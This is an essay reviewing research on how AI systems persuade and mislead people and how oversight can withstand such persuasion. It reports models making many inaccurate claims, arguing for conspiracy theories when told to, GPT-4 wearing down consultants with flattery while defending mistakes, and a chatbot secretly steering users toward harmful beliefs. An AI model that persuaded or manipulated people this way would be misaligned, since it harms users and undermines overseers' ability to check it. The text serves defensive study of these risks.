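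AI systems don't out-persuade every professional in every format. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), one study found that political messages written by GPT-4 were about as persuasive as those written by professional consultants. The messages were written in advance, so the model had no chance to answer objections.

### Why the AI systems win

An AI persuader's main advantage seems to be the number of facts, or apparent facts, it can produce. The elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues forced the AI systems to write at human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

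A larger study had already pointed to the same explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion on average.

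Giving the models personal information about participants increased their persuasiveness by less than half a point on average. Training made more difference. In one method, a second model learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each step, and the second model chose the one it scored highest. This method made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of the leading commercial models at the time.

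Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports that the most persuasive combination moved opinion by 15.9 points, but almost 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. When GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

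Few people seem to notice false claims, so they can't discount them. In the experiments with debaters and fundraisers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated (r = 0.05) to people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from true ones. Nobody can look up 37 claims in a 14-minute chat, so people may have judged the case by how well supported it looked.

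### Who stops a persuasive lie

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues show that a listener's protection depends heavily on the people who build and instruct the model. The standard version of GPT-4o argued for the theories as readily as the version without safeguards, and it raised belief almost as much (11.9 points, compared with 13.6).

The researchers later gave four newer models permission to invent evidence and randomly assigned 1,272 people to talk to one of them. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 21 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Because assignment was random, it is implausible that this difference arose because GPT-5.2's participants were better at resisting persuasion.

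Checking individual facts would not have fully protected these participants, because a model, like the prosecutor, can mislead without lying. In the first two experiments, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate.

Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the misled participants had another conversation, in which they learned that the model had deceived them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But they had someone to tell them about the deception straight away. Before the correction, the misleading conversations had increased participants' trust in AI more than the accurate ones had.

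People were more careful about what they would say in public. After the three compliant models argued for a theory, participants became only slightly more willing to post in its favour, and the changes were not statistically significant. They might still act privately on a belief they would hesitate to post.

### Consultants who pushed back

Most of these participants were chatting with a stranger about a topic someone else had chosen. Professionals might do better when they question an AI about their own work. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. They wrote 4,339 prompts, about 60 each, often asking the model to explain or justify its suggestions.

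GPT-4 often defended its original recommendation, and did so more intensely the harder a consultant pushed. It first added statistics that supported its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly reassurance.

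Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, warns that people may accept the model's output because it has persuaded them or worn them down. The study recorded the model's tactics and shows that asking a model to justify itself can produce more persuasion instead of a fair reassessment. But Walsh gives no figure for how often the consultants gave way, and without one the study doesn't show that their decisions suffered. A model should also defend a conclusion that is correct, though this one sometimes defended mistakes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently to a challenge.

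### How far the results reach beyond the laboratory

Nearly all of these conversations were short, and researchers paid most of the participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues doubt that many people would spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot if nobody paid them. However, participants in the study of 77,000 people could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, and they stayed for seven on average.

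The effects also fade. In the 77,000-person study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A follow-up with the debate study's participants 5 to 10 months later found that the AI systems' effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. A 2-point effect may not matter much to a voter months later, but the fading doesn't protect someone who has to approve a request at the end of the conversation, when the effect is largest.

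Repeated contact could make people more or less resistant. Liu and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while human persuaders did not. The researchers suggest that people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. Jones and colleagues saw the same decline when they told participants the correct answers, but no consistent decline when they didn't. Participants answered only five or ten questions in one sitting, so neither result settles how months of using the same assistant would affect resistance.

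The size of the effect also depends on how strongly people hold their views. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, criticise researchers for treating persuasion as a change between two survey answers. They examined conversations from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants had named. The people most invested in a theory often resisted, sometimes because they thought the chatbot was naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." This participant resisted the AI, but probably by holding on to a false belief.

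Some developers estimate how persuasive a model is by having it try to persuade another model instead of a person. But *Train Yourself as an LLM* suggests that this method may exaggerate how easily people give in, at least in a test where the model tries to get money from its partner.

### Do people know how easily an AI persuades them?

None of these experiments compared how well people expected to resist an AI with how well they did. Several asked people to describe themselves in other ways, but these descriptions were mostly poor predictors of the results.

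In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion through general traits, such as self-control, attitudes to advertising and enjoyment of hard thinking. Within each experiment, the scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to who was persuaded. When the researchers combined the experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded.

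That is a small difference. If an adviser persuades 70 percent of people with average scores, someone who scores as more resistant than about 84 percent of the population would still have a 66 percent chance of being persuaded. Most of the relationship came from the questions about thinking, as people who said they enjoyed mental effort were harder to persuade. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so those who had just changed their minds five times may have described themselves as easier to influence.

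Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more confident about questions in that subject and answered them more accurately, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. An expert who knows that she is usually right may therefore overestimate her ability to resist arguments that she is wrong.

Confidence in a particular answer was more useful, mainly when the answer was correct. Across the four experiments, as confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, a model's estimated chance of persuading someone fell from 82 to 60 percent if the person was right, but only from 83 to 77 percent if the person was wrong. But people could not rely on feeling sure to know whether they were right, since 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

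*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found somewhat better self-knowledge. The AI in this experiment tailored its arguments to each participant's personal information or style. People who rated themselves as less expert said that it had influenced them more, and their decisions were in fact more susceptible. Most users of the slanted writing assistants had not noticed any influence, but participants in this experiment often recognised that the AI was affecting them and changed their rankings anyway.

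In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users were harder to move.

| Study | What people said about themselves | Whether it predicted how easily the AI persuaded them |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | General susceptibility to persuasion | Weakly |
| Jones and colleagues | Expertise in the subject | No |
| *Annie, Are You Okay?* | Expertise | Yes, less expert people were easier to persuade |
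| Costello and colleagues | Trust in AI and frequency of use | Yes, trusting people moved more and frequent users less |
| *Train Yourself as an LLM* | AI literacy and trust in AI | No |

The study of 77,000 people and the comparisons with debaters, fundraisers and paid persuaders measured persuasion but not confidence in resisting it, so they can't show whether people were overconfident.

Even people who are harder to persuade than most have some reason for caution, because an AI model may still change their opinions. Costello and colleagues used participants' characteristics to estimate how much each person's belief would differ depending on which side the model argued. The estimated difference was 39 points for the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter.

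Jones and colleagues could have tested overconfidence directly in their third experiment by asking participants, before the last conversation, how likely they were to keep their answer. Without feedback, 52 percent of those with the bad adviser kept it. These participants would have greatly overestimated their resistance if they had predicted 90 percent on average, whereas a prediction of about half would have been accurate, even though nearly half of them gave way.

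## Can people be taught to see their own vulnerability?

If Jones's participants had known how easily an adviser could change their answers, they might have guarded those answers better. Psychologists have been trying to teach people something like this since 1961, when William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis studied beliefs that almost nobody questions. They thought people avoid arguments against such beliefs and become very confident in them without learning to defend them, so the first strong attack can greatly weaken the beliefs. McGuire compared these beliefs to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who has no resistance to disease. The remedy is *inoculation*, exposing people to a weakened attack so that they resist a stronger one later.

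### Refuting a weak attack first

McGuire and Papageorgis found that reading arguments for a belief did little to protect it, while reading objections together with their refutations did much more. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire then tested the two methods separately and together. He gave 168 University of Illinois students passages about health beliefs, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. The students thought they were taking a test of analytic ability.

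Some passages gave students two arguments for a belief, and others raised two objections to it and refuted them in detail. Another passage then attacked the belief, using either the objections the student had seen refuted or two new ones. Finally, the students rated how strongly they held each belief. Beliefs they had read nothing about averaged 12.44 out of 15.

| What students read before the attack | Belief after an attack with the refuted objections | Belief after an attack with new objections |
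|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.94 |
| Arguments for the belief | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

In this experiment, refutations alone protected the belief almost completely against the same objections but not at all against new ones. Students needed both kinds of passage to resist new objections. McGuire cites other experiments in which refutations alone did give some protection against new objections.

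The supporting arguments made students surer of their belief but did little to protect it from attack. Students who read only those arguments and faced no attack rated their belief at 13.48, higher than any other group. Among students whose belief was attacked, those who had read only the supporting arguments held it hardly more strongly than those who had read nothing beforehand.

The evidence that overconfidence causes this weakness is less direct. McGuire never asked students how well they expected to resist. He predicted that supporting arguments would help more if students first saw that their belief was vulnerable, but the order of the passages made hardly any difference. The protection against familiar objections may come simply from knowing the answers. Also, few people have heard a case against brushing their teeth, whereas most people with political opinions have already met some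 objections to them.

### Being told and being shown

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues tested more directly whether people resist persuasion better once they recognise that they can be fooled. In a pilot study, 888 students rated how much advertising affected them, and another 900 rated how much it affected the average student. The second group gave higher ratings. Each student answered only one question, so the gap can't have come from students comparing themselves with others as they filled in the form. As in other surveys of this kind, though, the gap doesn't show which ratings were wrong.

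In their main experiments, Sagarin and colleagues studied advertisements that use fake experts, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. In the first, they taught students to ask whether an advertisement's expert was a real authority on the product. Afterwards, students found advertisements with fake experts less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive. In the second, students' resistance to fake experts extended to new advertisements, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

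The third experiment, with 320 students, compared two ways of telling students that they were vulnerable. Some read that advertisements like these could fool them. Others first judged an advertisement with a fake expert and then read that, if they had found it even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. Only the second method produced significant resistance to fake experts in later advertisements.

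Students can easily agree that advertisements fool people and assume that this applies only to others. The students who read how many others had fallen for a phishing email made little use of that figure when predicting their own behaviour. Students have a harder time dismissing an answer they have just written down themselves.

The demonstration was rather unfair, though. A student who finds an advertisement "somewhat convincing" may like what it says about the product and not care who the man in the suit is. Telling her she was fooled teaches her that the researchers disapprove of her answer. The students also only rated advertisements and never had to decide whether to buy anything, so some may have learned which ratings the researchers wanted.

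### Why some warnings work

A short warning seems to work better against chatbots. Reed Orchinik and David Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a language model instructed to change their views. Beforehand, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

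The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. Participants without a warning had moved about 8 points on average on a 100-point scale, and warned participants moved about 2 points less, which suggests a reduction of a quarter. The two calculations weight the results differently, which matters because views moved much further on some topics than on others. But part of the 8 points was probably extreme answers drifting towards the middle, which a warning can't prevent. If drift accounted for 2 of the 8 points, the warning removed 2 of the remaining 6, or a third of the actual persuasion.

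Some warned participants may have felt persuaded but been reluctant to admit it. However, the larger experiment also measured which of two charities participants chose to receive a $100 donation, not just their stated opinions.

This warning succeeded where Sagarin's assertion failed, most likely because the warning was about the speaker. To accept the assertion, a student had to think less of her own judgement. Someone reading about chatbots only has to believe that a chatbot may be trying to persuade her, and she can argue back while still thinking she is hard to fool.

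*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. In its experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of it. One group first read a notice that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. The notice had no detectable effect on how much ChatGPT persuaded people, though the experiment could have missed a reduction of up to about a sixth.

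Other participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. This message reduced persuasion by 23 percent. A stronger version, which also linked the head of OpenAI to that party and showed him with one of its leaders, reduced it by 28 percent. People who read the stronger version wrote and argued more in the conversation. Suspecting that the speaker is on the other side gives a reader a much stronger reason to argue than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

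Sagarin's third experiment may also have been too small to detect a slight benefit from the assertion, since it had a tenth as many participants as Orchinik and Rand's. Nobody has yet compared an assertion about the listener with a warning about the chatbot in the same experiment.

Warnings about the speaker don't always work. They failed to reduce the influence of slanted writing assistants, perhaps because a suggestion the user accepts becomes part of her own text and doesn't look like somebody else's argument.

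In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) combined a warning with something close to Sagarin's demonstration. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. Labels then appeared on the earlier replies that used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery, so people could see that the manipulation had begun while the conversation still seemed ordinary.

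People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with them. Confidence in their belief ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups. It isn't clear how much the demonstration contributed, because the labels also explained each tactic and no group received only a plain warning.

The labels were also unusually accurate, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which ordinary users can't see. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

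### Telling good arguments from bad ones

A warning can reduce persuasion in two ways. It may make people better at telling good arguments from bad ones, or more suspicious of all arguments. For example, suppose an AI disputes a woman's answers to 100 two-choice questions. Without a warning, it persuades her 80 percent of the time when it is right and 40 percent of the time when it is wrong.

| Effect of the warning | Persuaded when the AI is right | Persuaded when the AI is wrong | Her correct answers if the AI is right 50 times | Her correct answers if the AI is right 10 times |
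|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 70 | 62 |
| More suspicion | 40% | 20% | 60 | 76 |
| Better discernment | 80% | 20% | 80 | 80 |

Suspicion halves how often the AI persuades her, whether it is right or wrong, so her being persuaded is no better a sign than before that the AI is right. Suspicion helps her when the AI is usually wrong, but when it is right half the time, she gets 10 fewer answers correct. Discernment helps in both cases. If the warning only made her more confident, her answers would stay as they are in the first row.

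DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages seem to have made people suspicious. The researchers had told ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the view that most academic economists hold, for instance that rent control does not improve the supply of affordable housing. So the people who resisted usually kept a belief that most experts reject. Among people who read no message, 34 percent completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who read the strongest message. Republicans had read that the model leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and both groups became harder to persuade, so they can't all have been responding to the model's actual lean.

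Orchinik and Rand found that their warning barely changed people's general trust in AI. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people remained open to good arguments. The political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the researchers could not score anyone's final opinion as right or wrong. They also did not test whether the warning would make people resist a chatbot correcting a false belief. In Smith's experiment, every chatbot was manipulative, so distrusting all of them would have worked perfectly.

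The exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM* aims to help people understand AI better. For about 15 minutes, participants play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the reply that would earn the higher reward. They also practise writing persuasive messages about losing weight. Like inoculation, this exposes people to persuasive techniques in a harmless setting.

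About half of the 274 participants did the exercise, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then dealt with one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to a charity, the second asked for money without naming a cause, and the third recommended hotels while promoting particular ones. The exercise lowered the odds of persuasion by 42 percent, which is a smaller drop in probability. For example, the second chatbot persuaded 32 percent of people who had watched the video, and odds 42 percent lower would bring that down to about 22 percent. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4 to 65 percent.

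People who had done the exercise were less persuaded by both the charity chatbot and the chatbot with no cause, which suggests that they had become more suspicious in general. The researchers also see some signs that they had become better at telling the two apart. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the exercise gave the charity an average of $72, compared with $63 for those who had not, and gave the other chatbot $43, compared with $61. But the money was imaginary, and these averages leave out everyone who refused.

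People who had done the exercise also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, which the researchers count as a good sign because they had classed its recommendations as ethical. But they also found that 23 percent of its sentences used biased information and 15 percent appealed to scarcity, so if the exercise had made people more discerning, they might have trusted the chatbot less.

### Learning from a fake phishing email

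Many companies routinely demonstrate vulnerability by sending employees simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining that the email was a test and how to spot the next one. Going by Sagarin's results, this should teach more than a lecture on how easily people fall for fraud.

A large trial in 2023 found that phishing training had only a small benefit. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, through eight months of simulated phishing emails. The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked saw one of four versions of a lesson. In the fifth, they saw an ordinary error page and never learned that they had been fooled. The share of emails that employees clicked on was, on average, 1.7 percentage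 points lower in the lesson groups.

The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but nearly 31 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails fell for the eighth.

The average of 1.7 points understates a lesson's effect on those who see it, because employees who had never clicked had never seen one. Suppose a third of the employees in the lesson groups had seen a lesson by a given month, and the lessons had no effect on the rest. The overall difference of 1.7 points would then mean a reduction in clicking of about 5 points among those who had seen one. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but still much smaller than the difference in click rates between a dull email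 and a tempting one.

Many employees hardly looked at the lesson. Depending on the version, between 37 and 51 percent of lessons ended as soon as they opened, and employees completed only 24 percent of all lessons. Sagarin's students, by contrast, read what the researchers gave them during an experiment. A nurse who immediately closes an unexpected web page may not realize that she was fooled.

Employees who completed an interactive lesson, which asked them questions about an example email, had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who opened one without finishing it. Each additional text-only lesson an employee completed was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds. The lessons may not have caused either difference, because only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons, and careful people may be more likely to finish one. Ho and colleagues argue that if carefulness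 alone explained the interactive result, employees who finished text lessons would also have clicked less. But finishing an interactive lesson required answering every question, while finishing a text lesson only required scrolling to the bottom of the page, so the employees who finished interactive lessons may have been more careful.

Earlier trials were no more encouraging. In a 15-month study of 14,000 employees, Lain and colleagues (2022) found that those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) points out that this training was voluntary, so compulsory training might do better. The hospital's annual security course was compulsory, but employees who had completed it recently clicked about as often as those who had completed it long before. In a smaller experiment, Lain and colleagues found that training helped slightly, but no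 more than emails warning of consequences for failing another test. The benefit may therefore come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists.

### Clicking again

Clicking on a simulated attack and then seeing the lesson may make people more likely to click again. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 17 simulated attacks on 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email had a 20 percent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 percent for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as jobs and habits that make some more likely to click on anything. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

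That doesn't mean the lesson did harm. Clicking may strengthen a habit that the lesson only partly weakens, and because everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, there was no comparison group without one. The hospital trial had such a group, and its lessons helped a little.

People do not seem to have learned to recognise the trick that had caught them. The increase was about 11 points when the next email used the same means of persuasion, and about 4 points when it used entirely different ones, such as curiosity instead of urgency. If they had learned to spot the trick, the increase should have been smaller when the means were the same.

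The increase almost disappeared after lessons that combined an appeal to emotion or simple rules of thumb with a request to report suspicious emails. Pointing out the warning signs in the email seemed to make matters slightly worse. There were only 17 emails, each with its own lesson, so something else about the emails might explain these differences.

Employees who engaged with the lesson were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that clicking without consequences may embolden people. If so, the lesson would produce confidence without skill, much like McGuire's supporting arguments. But the records don't show how safe employees felt, and those who engaged with the lesson may have differed from the others to begin with.

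Researchers who count only clicks on fake emails also can't tell whether employees are good at recognizing attacks or just suspicious of all email. An employee who stopped opening links would pass every test but miss messages she needed for her job. Hydari and colleagues found that employees who had clicked were also 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next simulated attack, but did not count how often those employees reported genuine emails.

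Laboratory studies have measured discernment directly by asking people to sort phishing emails from genuine ones. Ho and colleagues cite several in which people sorted the emails more accurately after training, so people can learn discernment, at least when they are paying attention to the task. But the improvement does not last. It had disappeared after four or five months in some studies, and after only a month in one.

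## Designing oversight that does not depend on the overseer's resistance

A rule that two people must confirm every large payment can protect a decision even if the people making it are as easy to persuade as ever. The benefits of phishing training can disappear within months, but such a rule doesn't wear off in the same way. Rules like this are especially useful for an *overseer*, a person who must check, approve or reject another party's output or request, because an overseer often can't avoid hearing that party's case.

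### How small failure rates add up

An overseer who gives in to a persuasive AI system in only 2 percent of conversations may seem reliable. But suppose she has 50 such conversations, with the same risk in each. Her chance of never giving in is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

She is therefore more likely than not to give in at least once. To have a 95 percent chance of resisting in all 50 conversations, she would need a failure rate of about 0.1 percent in each.

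The 36 percent figure depends on the conversations being independent. If one overseer in 50 always gives in and the others never do, the average failure rate is still 2 percent, but a randomly chosen overseer has a 98 percent chance of holding out every time. But an AI that learned which arguments had nearly worked could become harder to resist with each attempt.

### Testing overseers on cases with known answers

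This calculation requires the failure rate, and overseers can't supply it by reporting their confidence, since people in Jones's experiments were often wrong even when they felt very sure. An organisation can learn more by mixing cases with known answers into an overseer's ordinary work. Some should be bad requests backed by persuasive arguments, and others should be good requests, because otherwise an overseer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

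*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) proposes similar tests for government agencies that want staff to oversee an algorithm. Developers would first run quick, cheap laboratory studies of how members of the public use the algorithm, and then study how practitioners use it. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these experiments suggested that people could do the job the agency expected of them. It would also have to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, since the way judges use algorithms has changed over time.

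A perfect test score can be weak evidence that an overseer is reliable. An overseer who fails 2 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of passing 50 tests without a mistake. She would have to pass 149 in a row before the organisation could say with 95 percent confidence that her failure rate was below 2 percent, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing a whole team takes fewer cases per person but measures only the team's average failure rate.

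Writing enough convincing test cases takes a lot of work, and overseers may behave more carefully if they recognise the tests. The persuader in the tests may also be weaker than the one overseers will face. Some decisions also have no agreed answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose developer promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. This is unfair by the developer's standard, but an overseer could look at the candidates and reasonably disagree.

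### Limiting contact with the persuader

An organisation can also reduce the number of conversations. With 10 conversations instead of 50, the overseer who gives in during 2 percent of conversations has an 82 percent chance of resisting every time.

Some American teaching hospitals have taken a similar approach to drug companies by restricting gifts and sales visits. Many doctors believe that gifts influence their colleagues but not themselves, so asking them to resist may achieve little. The restrictions don't require doctors to notice the influence. In a study described by Carnegie Mellon University, these policies were associated with an 8.7 percent fall in the average promoted drug's market share, or about 1.7 percentage points from a starting share of 19.3 percent. The most common rule banned meals and other small gifts, and every hospital still allowed salespeople to visit doctors.

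Stricter policies may have a larger effect. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a systematic review, includes a 2020 study by Eisenberg and colleagues of opioid prescribing at American academic medical centres. The average prescriber supplied 1,323 days' worth of opioids a year. That total was 8.8 percent lower, or about 116 days, at centres that restricted gifts, speaking and consulting fees, and sales visits and required doctors to disclose their ties to companies. At centres with at least three of these four policies, it was 3.0 percent lower. A company barred from giving gifts may still be able to pay speaking fees, so partial restrictions may leave much of the influence in place.

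Disclosing a conflict of interest seems less effective than removing it. An earlier meta-analysis, *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, found no evidence that making companies disclose their payments worked. Eisenberg and colleagues found a reduction of only 2.5 percent in opioid prescribing where medical centres required disclosure. Restrictions also do little if the people they apply to don't know about them. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at two leading Californian universities could describe their institution's policy.

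Limiting contact can also keep out useful information. The review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* found that doctors adopted new medicines more slowly where institutions restricted drug marketing. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* cites a French bulletin's assessment of 1,038 new drugs and new uses for existing drugs. The bulletin rated only 1.3 percent as major advances, found that 52 percent offered nothing new, and judged that almost 17 percent should never have reached the market. Delay is therefore usually harmless, but it could be serious for a patient who needs one of the 13 or so major advances. A hospital can reduce this risk by getting its information about new drugs from someone who doesn't sell them.

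An AI system's overseer could similarly read a short written request instead of having an open-ended conversation. In Jones's third experiment, an adviser that only stated an answer persuaded far fewer people than one that discussed it. The overseer couldn't ask questions, so written requests suit routine approvals better than unfamiliar problems.

### Settling the criteria first

Forensic scientists have a method for limiting the influence of information they can't avoid. A DNA sample from a crime scene is often hard to interpret because it may be damaged or contain DNA from several people. An analyst who already knows the suspect's DNA profile may interpret a doubtful mark as part of that profile. The 2008 letter *Sequential Unmasking* proposed that the analyst interpret the crime-scene sample and record the result before seeing the suspect's profile.

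In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) developed this into a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*. Examiners analyse the trace from the crime scene, state how confident they are in their analysis, and then look at the suspect's sample. They may revise their first analysis afterwards, but only within limits. If an examiner records that part of a fingerprint is too smudged to use and later decides that it matches the suspect, her notes will show that she changed her mind after seeing the suspect's print.

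Most of the evidence for this procedure comes from experiments like the one with five fingerprint experts, which show that irrelevant information can sway examiners. These experiments are good evidence of the problem, but weaker evidence of how many mistakes the procedure prevents in real cases. The procedure also takes time, and sometimes somebody has to decide which facts an examiner needs. A large laboratory can give that job to a case manager, who knows the whole case and passes on only what is relevant, but a consultant working alone can't divide the work this way.

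An overseer can likewise write down her own answer before she sees an AI's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. But Jones's participants had also recorded their answers before talking to the adviser, and many gave up answers they had been almost certain of. An initial answer offers more protection if the overseer also decides beforehand what kind of evidence would justify changing it. For example, she might require a document from an independent source, not just a better explanation from the AI.

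She should also decide in advance what to do if she remains unsure. The right default depends on the harm each mistake would cause. Suppose approving a bad request does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, and let *p* be the chance that the request is good. Approval is the better choice only if

9 × (1 − *p*) < *p*

which means that *p* must be above 90 percent. An overseer who works this out before hearing the case can't unconsciously lower the standard because she has come to like the argument.

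A strict standard can also change what the persuader offers. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge required only a 50 percent chance of guilt, so she convicted 30 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones. If she commits to convicting only at 90 percent, the prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that leads her to convict all 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones. She then reaches the right verdict in about 97 of 100 cases instead of 70.

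This works only because the prosecutor can produce stronger evidence. If no investigation could raise the chance of guilt above 80 percent, the judge would have to acquit everyone. An equally strict overseer would reject every good request whose merits nobody could prove.

### Checking claims and learning the results

Consultants who challenged GPT-4 found that questioning an AI can just produce more persuasion, so Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat. An overseer won't have time to check every claim, but a small sample can reveal a careless or dishonest persuader. Suppose an AI makes 37 claims and 11 are false. If the overseer checks five at random, she has about an 85 percent chance of finding at least one false claim.

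The overseer must choose the sample herself, because an AI that chose which sources to show her would probably choose the good ones. Even a full check would not reveal important facts that the AI left out. A single false claim may be an honest mistake, so it should lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

Feedback after the decision also helps, as Jones and colleagues found when participants learned whether their adviser had been right. In many jobs people find out late or never, but an organisation can thoroughly investigate a random sample of decisions. Suppose an overseer follows an AI's advice 500 times, and auditors pick 25 of those cases at random and establish whether the advice was right. If the advice is wrong 10 percent of the time, the auditors have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one error. If the AI gives bad advice only once, in the case that matters most,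 they have a 5 percent chance of examining that case.

Audits can expose an unreliable adviser but may miss one that stays honest until a lie becomes worthwhile. An overseer should therefore always check the decisions that could do the most harm, however good the adviser's record.

### Adding an opposing advocate

An overseer who can't check a claim herself may be able to hear from someone with a reason to attack it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. The proposal assumes that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. If so, an opponent will make false claims less convincing by a larger margin than true ones.

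*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. A debater can then quote a passage that the judge would otherwise never have read. By 2024, experiments with AI models as judges had found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer on their own when there was no hidden text.

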